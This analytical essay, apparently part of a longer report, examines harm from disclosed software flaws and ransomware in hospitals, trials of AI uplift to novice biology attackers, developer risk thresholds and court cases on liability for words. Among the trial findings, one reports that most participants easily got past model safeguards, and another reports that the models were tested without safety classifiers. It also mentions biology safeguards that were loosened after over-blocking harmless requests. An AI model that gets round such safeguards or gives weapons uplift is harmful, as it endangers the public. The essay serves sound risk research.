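The best-known measurement of the early links is now old. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) used data from 11 million Windows computers running Symantec security software. It searched old download records for files that Symantec had since identified as exploiting known flaws, and found that attackers had used 18 of the flaws before they became public. These "zero-day" attacks lasted 312 days on average before disclosure, and for 15 of the 18 flaws, they hit fewer than 1,000 of the computers.

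The number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000 after disclosure. The original attackers already had an exploit, but publication seems to have helped many others, who either copied that exploit or wrote their own.

The exact multiples are unreliable because the researchers counted downloads before disclosure and antivirus detections afterwards. A detection may also mean that the software blocked the attack, so the number of victims may not have risen as much as the number of attacks. Attackers were already exploiting all 18 flaws before disclosure, so the multiples can't show what happens when a researcher publishes a flaw that nobody is using. Bilge and Dumitras also found that, among flaws that attackers began to exploit only after disclosure, exploits for 42% appeared within 30 days. That figure shows how quickly attackers can react, but it leaves out the flaws they never exploited.

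Attackers exploit only a small share of published flaws. *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (2018) cites research that put the share at about 15% and falling. The security firm VulnCheck now puts it near 1.4%, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). The two figures may be based on different definitions of exploitation, and neither includes attacks that nobody noticed.

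A low share can still mean many dangerous flaws. By mid-November, the total for 2026 had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for all of 2025, and VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. If attackers exploit 1.4% of these, that is about 1,400 flaws. The average is also a poor guide to any one flaw, because a serious mistake in software that millions of people use attracts attackers much more than a minor one in an obscure program.

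### PHP2Shell and the race to patch

Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's developers privately, so that a fix, or patch, is ready when the flaw is published. Users then have to install the patch before attackers work out how to exploit the flaw. Attackers can learn about the flaw from the patch itself by comparing the old code with the new.

The developers of PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, planned to release patches for two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, on 21 October 2026. Word apparently leaked early. Tsai (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, collects reports from that day of websites going offline as a precaution. Amazon later found that someone had tried to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the patches. Either the leak had already reached an attacker or somebody had found the flaws independently. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation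 Started Days Before Patches*, reports that mass activity did not begin until shortly after the patches came out.

Most of that activity achieved nothing. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) counts 209,276 attempts against the company's decoy servers by 28 October, but only two confirmed successes, both from the same attacker. However, Corvin's *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (2026) reports 24 compromised firewalls and a breach of a network linked to the US government. No public report connects PHP2Shell with an injury, but it is too early to call it harmless. Many servers run outdated versions of PHP, according to Arghire, and attackers can exploit a flaw for years.

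### WannaCry and the English hospitals

In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that it had apparently stolen from the US National Security Agency. One of them exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. On 12 May, ransomware called WannaCry began infecting computers around the world. The link from publication to attack is exceptionally clear because WannaCry contained the leaked exploit and used it to spread from one computer to the next.

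Failure to install a patch was also a cause. Microsoft had released one in March, but *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) cites a National Audit Office finding that none of the affected health organisations in England had followed official advice to install it. Without the leak, criminals might still have built their own exploit by studying the patch, but matching an intelligence agency's tool would have taken considerable skill and probably more than two months.

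WannaCry infected 34 trusts, the organisations that run England's public hospitals and some other health services. Ghafur and colleagues compared them with uninfected trusts and found that the infected trusts admitted about 6% fewer patients that week and cancelled about 13,500 extra outpatient appointments. Five of them sent emergency ambulances elsewhere. Across England, at least 139 cancelled appointments were for patients with possible cancer.

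The researchers found no rise in deaths in accident and emergency (A&E) departments. There were 310 in England that week, compared with about 321 expected. However, such deaths are rare, so the study could have missed a modest increase. Its confidence interval allows for up to about 0.1 extra deaths per infected trust per day, or roughly 20 over the week.

The study also left out patients who died on a ward, at home or months later because of a delayed diagnosis. Ghafur and colleagues call mortality a crude measure of harm. England was also lucky, because a security researcher stopped WannaCry from spreading on the evening of the first day.

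A later study, mainly about sharing patient data, did find a link with deaths. Zhang, Ashrafian and colleagues (2023) report in *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* that trusts hit by WannaCry had a higher mortality index for 2017 than other trusts, after adjusting for factors such as staffing and bed occupancy. The attack probably doesn't explain this difference. About a week of disruption would have to be extraordinarily deadly to shift a figure for the whole year, and hospitals that neglected their computers may have had other problems. Zhang and colleagues say only that the association needs further investigation.

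### Two deaths during attacks

In September 2020, ransomware disabled much of Düsseldorf University Hospital in Germany. An ambulance carrying a 78-year-old woman had to go to another city, which delayed her treatment by about an hour, and she died. The attackers apparently got in through a flaw in Citrix networking software that had been public for about nine months. If so, this is one of the few cases where every step from a disclosed flaw to a patient's death can at least be identified.

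German prosecutors investigated whether the attackers had committed negligent homicide, but could not establish that the attack caused the patient's death. She was so ill that she might well have died even at the nearer hospital, so nobody can show that the case passes the counterfactual test. Prosecutors have to meet a high standard of proof, however, and their failure to meet it does not mean the delay was harmless.

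The second death has a better-documented link to an attack. In June 2024, criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that processes blood tests for several large London hospitals. A year later, King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust said that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption. Its investigation found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result caused by the attack.

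The patient might have died even without this contributing factor, and the trust did not publish enough detail for outsiders to judge. There is also no public proof that the attackers got into Synnovis through a published flaw. The death is evidence that ransomware can kill, but it provides very little evidence about the dangers of publishing flaws.

### Ransomware and hospital deaths

A single case rarely shows whether a patient would have survived without the attack, so Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay studied many attacks together in *Hacked to Pieces?* (2026). They built a database of ransomware attacks on American hospitals from 2016 to 2021 and linked it to claims from Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly covers people over 65.

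The researchers compared patients who were in hospital when an attack began with patients who had gone home during the previous five weeks. Patients still in hospital on any given day tend to be sicker than those who have gone home, so the researchers made the same comparison at other hospitals and subtracted the difference they found there. All these patients had arrived before the attack became known, so a change in who came to the hospital cannot explain the result.

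Neprash and colleagues found that an attack raised the risk of dying in hospital by 1.27 or 1.40 percentage points, depending on the comparison group, which is about one extra death for every 70 to 80 patients. The estimate hardly changed when they adjusted for patients' age and illnesses, but it was less certain when they left out the two largest attacks.

They describe the increase as 34–38%, relative to an average death rate of about 3.7% across the sample. The proportional increase was probably smaller for the patients caught in an attack, because they were sicker and more likely to die anyway. Judging by similar patients elsewhere, 5% or 6% of them would probably have died without an attack, so the increase was more like 20–25%. If so, most of those who died in an attacked hospital would have died without the attack, and prosecutors in a single case will usually have the same difficulty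 as those in Düsseldorf.

Two other results make the evidence less clear. In an earlier draft, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital. This may mean that some patients who died in hospital would otherwise have died soon after going home, or that the study was too small to detect a real rise. Neprash and colleagues also found no increase in deaths among patients already at neighbouring hospitals, even though these hospitals took in many of the displaced patients. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* links one attack to disruption nearby, but such disruption does not always cause deaths.

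An earlier version of the analysis estimated that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients over the six years, according to Paubox, an email security company. Nobody knows how many of these deaths began with a published flaw. McGlave and colleagues say that attackers typically get in through known flaws or through phishing, in which an employee clicks on a link in a deceptive email. Phishing can work without a software flaw. To estimate how many deaths disclosure caused, researchers would need to know how the attackers entered each hospital and whether they would have found another way in.

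### Would secrecy be safer?

People who favour disclosure accept that it increases attacks but argue that secrecy is worse. A hospital can't protect itself from a flaw it has never heard of, while criminals or spies who have found it can use it for months. Publicity also gives software companies a reason to fix a flaw quickly. Supporters of "full disclosure" would publish even before a patch exists, partly because they expect the resulting attacks to pressure the company.

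The evidence on whether disclosure is worth the risk is mixed. Bilge and Dumitras cite one study that found disclosure improves security and another, using more limited data, that did not find equally strong evidence. Two theoretical analyses reached opposite conclusions about whether companies would patch a flaw immediately once it was disclosed. Bilge and Dumitras also report that companies prioritize flaws that are public or about to become public, which supports the argument that disclosure gives companies an incentive to patch.

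A patch protects only those who install it, and hospitals are often slow to do so. They may depend on old software or be reluctant to interrupt machines that patients need. Extra security can also harm patients. Krebs on Security (2019) describes a Vanderbilt University study of more than 3,000 hospitals, about a tenth of which had had a data breach. Death rates among heart patients rose in the months and years after a breach, and the researchers blamed the security measures hospitals introduced in response. The study found an association, and hospitals with breaches may differ from others, but extra security steps could plausibly slow urgent care.

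The case for disclosure is strongest when researchers publish a flaw together with a patch and leave out the exploit. Defenders then learn what to fix, while attackers still have to write the exploit themselves. The leak behind WannaCry, by contrast, gave criminals a working exploit. Microsoft had already released a patch, so the leak did little for hospitals beyond giving them a reason to install it sooner.

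## Do AI models give would-be attackers real help?

AI models help novices answer difficult biology questions, but the largest trial in a physical laboratory did not find that they made novices significantly more likely to complete the main practical tasks. That trial and the leading trial of computer-based tasks both used models from mid-2025, which are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. No publicly known biological attack has involved help from an AI model.

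Researchers can study AI models more directly than bomb manuals or old chemistry papers because they can give a model to some volunteers and not to others, sometimes before the developer releases it. They can't go back and withhold a published manual from half of its readers.

### How researchers measure uplift

Uplift is how much some information or tool increases a person's chance of success. In a typical uplift trial, researchers randomly assign volunteers to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. All the volunteers attempt the same task, and assessors grade the results without knowing who could use AI.

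Including an internet-only group makes the experiment a counterfactual test. If a model only repeats what volunteers could easily find in an online textbook, the two groups should do equally well.

Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they assign a harmless task that requires similar skills, or ask for written answers or a plan. Written tests are quick and cheap to run, but a good plan is further from an actual injury than a working laboratory sample.

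### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 people from the Boston area, most of them undergraduates. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Seventy-seven could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet. Everyone first had four hours of training in how to use AI.

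The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate programs that screen out dangerous requests, so the trial may have measured more help than an ordinary customer would get.

The five tasks modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the stand-in. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome was success in all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The table gives the success rates, with the rate in the AI group divided by the rate in the internet group. (For four of the single tasks, the percentages follow from the differences and ratios in the paper.)

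| Task | With AI models | Internet only | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing the virus | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
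| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

Only four people with models and five without them completed the core tasks, and no single task showed a statistically significant difference. Growing cells came closest (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of those with models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of those without, a significant difference (P = 0.025). This is weaker evidence than the main result because it excludes people who dropped out and is one of several comparisons. But the group with models also succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts, so the models probably helped with this task.

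People with AI access also tended to get further before they failed, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI access would make success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval was 0.74 to 2.62, which runs from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling. They added this analysis after seeing how few people had completed the tasks, so it needs confirmation from another trial.

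The group with AI models and the group without them both named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Handling living cells depends partly on tacit knowledge, which a video may convey better than text. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

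The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the companies that made the models, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board. However, Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome in advance, and an independent statistician assigned the participants.

### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on work done entirely at a computer. Its 57 novices attempted eight sets of tasks relevant to biological weapons, ranging from multiple-choice questions to programming problems for which they had up to 13 hours. Accuracy was about 5% without models and over 17% with them, an odds ratio of 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

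The paper's phrase "4.16× more accurate" slightly overstates a very large effect, because 4.16 is a ratio of odds. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. At 5% accuracy, the odds are 5/95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives about 0.22, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 18%. Novices with models were therefore about three and a half times as accurate.

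Novices with models also scored higher than experts on three of the four question sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert results. The experts could use the internet but had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often scored higher alone than when a novice used them, so some novices must have ignored good answers or made them worse. Others may have copied the model's answer. Copying counts as uplift on a test, but it would be less useful to someone who had to carry out the work.

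The models gave no advantage on one long virology test, where participants averaged 0.53 with them and 0.58 without. Zhang and colleagues think this is because they gave every participant the key scientific paper, which removed the need to search for it. If so, having the right paper may have helped about as much as having the models. But the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and the models refused some requests, so this result is weak evidence about other long tasks.

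The design is less rigorous than the laboratory trial's. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy did the short-answer sets, six of the eight, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, usually did one longer task each. The interval around 4.16 is narrow enough to rule out chance, but most of the sets had only a few participants.

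Zhang and colleagues also report that about 90% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards, and conclude that the safeguards hardly work. That conclusion is too strong, because some of the questions may not have triggered any safeguard, and developers have since added stronger ones. The researchers acknowledge that their paper could be an attention hazard, because people with little training could learn from it that a model might compensate for their inexperience. They published overall results but left out operational details, arguing that concealing the problem would make it harder to manage.

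### Why the two trials differ

Both trials used models of roughly the same generation, so improvements in the models can't explain the difference. The most likely explanation is the type of work. A computer task is finished once the answer is right, but someone in a laboratory also has to keep cells alive and notice when they look unhealthy. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review comparing the two trials, also suggests uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

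In the laboratory trial, the models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often supplied wrong sequences and materials when people asked for help with assembling DNA. A specialist might have spotted these errors, but novices had to discover them through failed attempts. People with models first requested materials sooner than people without them, but took about as long to request the right ones.

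The internet group in the laboratory also had eight weeks, unlimited attempts and plenty of videos. When their cells died, they knew something was wrong, whereas someone who gives a wrong answer on a written test usually gets no such signal. These advantages probably narrowed the gap between the groups in the laboratory.

The results may also conflict less than they appear to, because the laboratory trial's interval for the core tasks is wide enough that models could have doubled the success rate.

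### What the trials can say about harm

The laboratory trial's main weakness is its low statistical power. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The tasks turned out to be much harder, and with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

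The volunteers' motives also differ from an attacker's. Hong's participants earned an hourly wage and a bonus for finishing, and couldn't study outside their sessions, whereas a determined attacker could work for years and get much better at questioning a model. The trial also provided materials and a laboratory, which an attacker would have to obtain without anyone noticing. The trial could therefore make the models look more or less useful than they would be in a real attack. Laboratory skill also has no bearing on the shootings and suicides in which people had used a chatbot.

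Trained scientists may also be a concern. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases from September 2026 in which the AI company Anthropic found scientists using its Claude models for research that could have supported biological weapons. The users included state-backed research groups, according to *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026). That title overstates the evidence, because much legitimate research could also support a weapon. Still, these users already had training, and neither novice trial can show how much a model would help people like them.

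The age of the models matters just as much. Both trials included the best models of mid-2025, the newest of which became available partway through. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, experts scored 0.22 and Zhang's novices using models scored 0.28. By September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on its own. The conditions differed, but the gap is too large to dismiss. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

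### Other uplift trials

Earlier trials mostly found no clear effect. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two trials from 2024 that found no significant uplift: a randomised trial with 15 teams (P = 0.64) and an Anthropic trial with 30 experts. An eight-person laboratory trial by Anthropic in 2025 also found no evidence of uplift, but it was so small that it could detect only a very large effect.

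Anthropic's later planning trials had different results. According to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. Compared with the internet-only plans, plans scored 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times as high with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. Of the seven developers the institute compared, only Anthropic had run such a trial.

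The AI company Reflection tested a more recent model, Beam, in a small trial described in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Some used an early version of Beam, and others used Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. Reflection concluded that neither model materially increased novices' capabilities.

The trial doesn't support that conclusion. Participants could use only their assigned model, so there was no internet-only group, and a developer would need to rule out uplift over the internet. The sample was also small, and one participant's result was far from the others. The comparison with Kimi K3 does address the narrower question of how much releasing Beam adds. If attackers can already use an equally helpful model, it adds little, which is a case of counterfactual possession. But if every developer compares its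 model only with the latest rival, each release can look harmless while the total help available keeps growing.

Reflection's trial also didn't involve laboratory work, though the company says it has begun laboratory trials of more capable models. No public laboratory trial as large as Hong's seems to have tested the models of late 2026.

### How developers turn results into decisions

Developers usually have to decide whether to release a model, and with which safeguards, before anyone could complete an eight-week trial. In 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would give dangerous uplift, according to its *System card* (2025).

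The company now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 defines:

- A model reaches **CB-1** if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. This threshold concerns known weapons.
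- A model reaches **CB-2** if it can do the job of the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier to new weapons. A well-funded team would be able to use the model instead of recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists.

Anthropic combines automated tests with exercises in which experts try to plan an attack using a version of the model with its safeguards removed, and no single score determines the outcome. The experts rate how much the model helps, or its uplift, from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (rare insights that few specialists could offer). Biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. The chemists disagreed so much that their scores may depend as much on the expert as on the model.

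Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Opus 5.5's results differed only modestly from those of Mythos 5.1, and it shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, including few original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes only an expert would catch. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards it had applied to two earlier models.

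In November 2026, Anthropic reached the same judgement about CB-2 for Claude Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes results from an exercise in which teams wrote research plans with the model in 16 hours. Graders estimated that reproducing the plans without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for plans written with Opus 5.5. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Across the two scenarios, 27 of the 32 participants said they could not have completed the task in that time without the model.

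These figures are opinions about what would have happened without the model. The laboratory trial gives a reason to distrust such opinions, because participants without access to models became more confident in the models, while those who used them lost confidence. A longer plan would also take longer to reproduce, whether or not it would work. The low feasibility scores support Anthropic's decision better than the estimates of time saved do.

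Anthropic released the model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The harm a model could enable therefore depends on how well the safeguards and vetting work, as well as on the model's knowledge.

### Are the thresholds in the right place?

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably falls short of CB-2, but says Anthropic should specify what result would have crossed the threshold. Each model does slightly better than the last, and he doubts that this method would predict a sudden jump in ability. His criticism is fair, because without a stated limit, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic is applying a standard or adjusting it to each new model.

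Mowshowitz also objects, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, that Anthropic has made CB-2 harder to reach. He says the threshold used to cover models that could significantly help people seeking new weapons, but now covers only models that can replace world-leading specialists. Anthropic called this a clarification in its system card, but its *Risk Report* (2026) lists it as an updated threshold. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it placed the model below CB-2, but said that this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models and that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Under the older wording, that admission might have been enough to put Mythos 5 above the threshold.

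An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, urges Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties, run larger exercises with people and commission independent risk assessments. Larger exercises would be especially useful because the main one for Mythos 5.1 involved only five biologists, each paired with an AI specialist.

### When a small uplift could matter

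Even a modest uplift could matter if the possible harm is enormous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of someone causing a deadly epidemic in a given year is 1 in 10,000, and that the epidemic would kill 10 million people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year. If AI models made success 1.4 times as likely, the expected toll would rise by 400, though in almost every year nobody would die. The low end of Hong's pooled interval would instead reduce the expected toll by 260, and the high end would raise it by 1,620.

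An attack also takes several steps, and small advantages can multiply. If a model made each of five independent steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole attack would be about 5.4 times as likely to succeed. If it helped with only one of the five, the attack would be at most 1.4 times as likely to succeed, and if the attacker had no chance of completing one of the steps, the attack would fail even with help on the others. Hong's separate results for each task are therefore useful, because they suggest that the models helped more with growing cells than with assembling DNA.

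The usual statistical test is also poorly suited to judging the risk of a catastrophe. It assumes no effect unless the data rule that out, which is reasonable when a company is trying to prove that a new drug works. A developer worried about mass deaths needs to know how large the uplift could plausibly be, so the upper limit of 2.62 is more relevant than the absence of a significant difference.

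This argument can justify precautions before anyone has proved that a model is dangerous, but not every precaution, because safeguards also obstruct useful work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut that model's biology blocks by about 85% because they were stopping too many harmless requests. The company continued to block work with both beneficial and dangerous uses in fields such as virology and toxicology. Delays to medical research can also cause deaths, which should be weighed against the deaths that safeguards might prevent.

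### Why a test score is not a step towards an attack

A model can score well on a test without making an attack more likely, because the test covers only part of the causal chain. Across the two 2026 trials, models more than tripled accuracy on written tasks but had no clear effect on the core laboratory work.

Some tests may not measure the skill they are meant to. In one of Anthropic's automated tests, a model has to design DNA that would get past suppliers' checks. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten targets. But Anthropic says the grading can pass designs that would not work and reject some that might, and it plans to retire the test because it doubts the scores reflect biological success.

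Low test scores are more informative than high ones, because a model that can't answer questions about a technique is unlikely to be much help to a novice attempting it. Developers could once use a poor result as evidence that a model was safe, but this is becoming harder as scores rise. Mythos 5.1 scored more than twice as high as experts on the Virology Capabilities Test and passed Anthropic's threshold for notable ability on both of the company's long virology tasks. High scores don't show how much a model would help someone in a laboratory, so developers now have to rely more on expert opinion or on slow, expensive trials with people.

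## When do courts hold that words caused an injury?

A court can accept that words led to an injury and still decide that the speaker owes nothing. Besides causation, judges consider whether the speaker had a duty to protect the victim, whether someone else's choice should end the speaker's responsibility, and whether the law protects the words as free speech. Most of the leading cases are American, and American courts protect speech more strongly than courts in most other countries.

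### Which questions are about causation?

Lawyers call the first step *cause in fact*, and courts usually test it by asking whether the injury would have happened without the defendant's conduct. A person suing for damages has to show that it probably would not have, and a prosecutor has to prove this beyond reasonable doubt. Courts make an exception when each of two causes was enough to produce the injury on its own. If two people start separate fires that merge and burn down a house, neither can escape liability by arguing that the other fire would have destroyed it anyway. The same reasoning could apply if an attacker had studied two manuals and either would have been enough.

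Conduct can be a cause in fact of an injury and still be too remote for liability. If a murderer drove to the scene, his driving lessons may be a cause of the death, but no court would hold the instructor liable. The rules that set this limit are called *proximate cause*. The main one is *foreseeability*, which asks whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position could have expected harm of this general kind.

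Harm from information usually also involves an *intervening act*, such as a reader's decision to attack someone. Another person's crime often ends the liability of someone who acted earlier. But American courts make an exception if the risk of that crime is what made the earlier conduct careless. Someone who lends a gun to a man who is threatening to shoot his neighbour can't avoid liability by saying the man chose to fire it. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as an intervening act too, with exceptions such as when a hospital had custody of a suicidal patient.

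In 1970, a Los Angeles radio station broadcast the whereabouts of a disc jockey as he drove around the area, and offered cash to the first listener to reach him. Two teenagers raced after him in separate cars, and one of them forced another driver, Ronald Weirum, off the road and killed him. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), the California Supreme Court upheld a $300,000 award against the station because the contest made reckless driving likely. Since the broadcast was true, this is one of the few cases in which a court has found an information hazard responsible for a death, though the prize must have mattered at least as much as the information.

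| Question | Type |
|---|---|
| Would the injury have happened without the words? | Causation |
| Could the speaker have foreseen this kind of injury? | Partly a factual forecast, partly policy |
| Did another person choose to do the harm? | Fact |
| Should that choice end the speaker's liability? | Policy |
| Did the speaker have a duty to protect the victim? | Mostly policy |
| Does the law protect the words as speech? | Policy |

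Free speech is a separate defence. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), Americans may advocate crime unless they intend to produce imminent lawless action and their words are likely to produce it. Of these requirements, only likelihood concerns causation. If somebody reads a book and commits a murder a year later, the book may have been essential to the crime, but the murder was not imminent.

### Bans before publication

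When a government tries to stop a publication, judges have to predict harm that has not yet happened. In June 1971, the US government tried to prevent *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American involvement in Vietnam. The Supreme Court ruled against the government, six to three. Justice Potter Stewart, joined by one other justice, agreed with officials that some of the documents should stay secret, but voted against the ban because he could not say that disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people.

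Very few information hazards would pass Stewart's test. "Surely" rules out a small chance of an enormous disaster, and "immediate" rules out research like the nitazene papers, which criminals took up decades later. The test reflects a judgement that censorship is usually worse than the harm it prevents, so information can fail the test and still be dangerous. The harm feared from publishing the Pentagon Papers doesn't seem to have happened. Erwin Griswold, who had argued the government's case, wrote in 1989 that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from the publication.

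The government had more success in 1979 against *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin. Howard Morland, a journalist without a security clearance, had worked out the basic principle of the hydrogen bomb from unclassified sources and interviews. The Atomic Energy Act allows courts to block the disclosure of secret nuclear data, and the government argued that the Act covered Morland's article even though he had pieced the information together himself.

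Judge Robert Warren temporarily banned publication of the article in March 1979. He did not think it was a do-it-yourself guide, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country to develop a hydrogen bomb faster. He reasoned that wrongly banning the article would restrict the freedom of the press, but wrongly allowing it could lead to nuclear annihilation. Warren held that the case met Stewart's test, but a possible contribution to a bomb years later is neither sure nor immediate. He was instead weighing a low probability against a huge harm, as people now do with AI and biological weapons.

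The ban lasted about six months. In September, while the magazine's appeal was pending, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue. The lawsuit was also an attention hazard, because people could infer from it that the article was worth reading.

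Five countries already had hydrogen bombs by then. India in 1998 and North Korea in 2017 said they had tested their own. No public evidence shows that either used Morland's article, though neither would have much reason to admit it. Either country would first have needed a working fission bomb and the experienced staff to build one, so the article would probably have saved it little time.

### Three lawsuits against publishers

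Judges ruling after an injury don't have to predict whether harm will occur, but they still reached very different results in three cases where readers were harmed or harmed others.

*Herceg v. Hustler* concerned a 1981 magazine article that described a dangerous sexual practice, with repeated warnings that it was often fatal and that readers should not attempt it. A 14-year-old boy in Texas died attempting it, and a copy of the magazine was near his body, open at the article. A jury awarded damages to his mother and to the friend who found him, but a federal appeals court reversed the verdict in 1987. The only claim tried was incitement, and the judges held that an article describing a practice and urging people to avoid it could not meet that standard.

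Two mushroom enthusiasts needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which mushrooms were safe to eat. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court held that the publisher was not liable. The court ruled that strict liability, which makes a manufacturer pay for injuries from a defective product even if it was careful, does not extend to the ideas in a book. It also ruled that the publisher had no duty to check an author's facts. The court distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them much as they use a compass, and suggested that software might be similar to the charts.

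In *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), by contrast, an appeals court reinstated a lawsuit that the trial judge had dismissed under *Brandenburg*. The families of the *Hit Man* victims had sued the manual's publisher, Paladin Press, for aiding and abetting the murders. The appeals court held that the First Amendment does not protect someone who intentionally gives a criminal detailed instructions. For the purposes of that ruling, Paladin had conceded that it intended to help criminals. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and Paladin settled in May 1999, shortly before the trial. Its insurer paid the families several million dollars, and Paladin stopped selling the book.

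The strength of the causal evidence doesn't explain these outcomes. The evidence was probably strongest in *Winter*, where the readers ate the mushrooms because they trusted the book, yet the publisher won without a trial. In *Herceg* the victim was a child who may never have heard of the practice before he read about it. The evidence was weakest in *Rice*, because James Perry was an experienced criminal whom someone had hired to kill.

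The cases differ much more in what the publishers intended and in what the claimants had to prove. Paladin conceded that it had written for murderers, while *Hustler* had warned its readers and Putnam had not tried to hurt anyone. Paladin might have won if it had not conceded its intentions and had filled the book with warnings, even though Perry could have used the book in the same way. The information in *Winter* was false, so the book was not an information hazard in Bostrom's sense. A publisher with no duty to check its facts for readers' safety could defend an accurate book even more easily.

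### A conviction for words to one person

*Commonwealth v. Carter* is a rare case in which a court convicted someone of killing with words alone. Conrad Roy, aged 18, killed himself in Massachusetts in July 2014. His 17-year-old girlfriend, Michelle Carter, had encouraged him to do it by text message for weeks. During the attempt he became frightened and stopped. She told him by phone to go back, and did not call for help.

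Judge Lawrence Moniz convicted Carter of involuntary manslaughter in 2017, after a trial without a jury. He based the conviction on her instruction and her failure to get help, not on the weeks of messages. In his view, Roy had broken the "chain of self-causation" when he stopped, so what happened next depended on those two things. The state's highest court upheld the conviction in 2019, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

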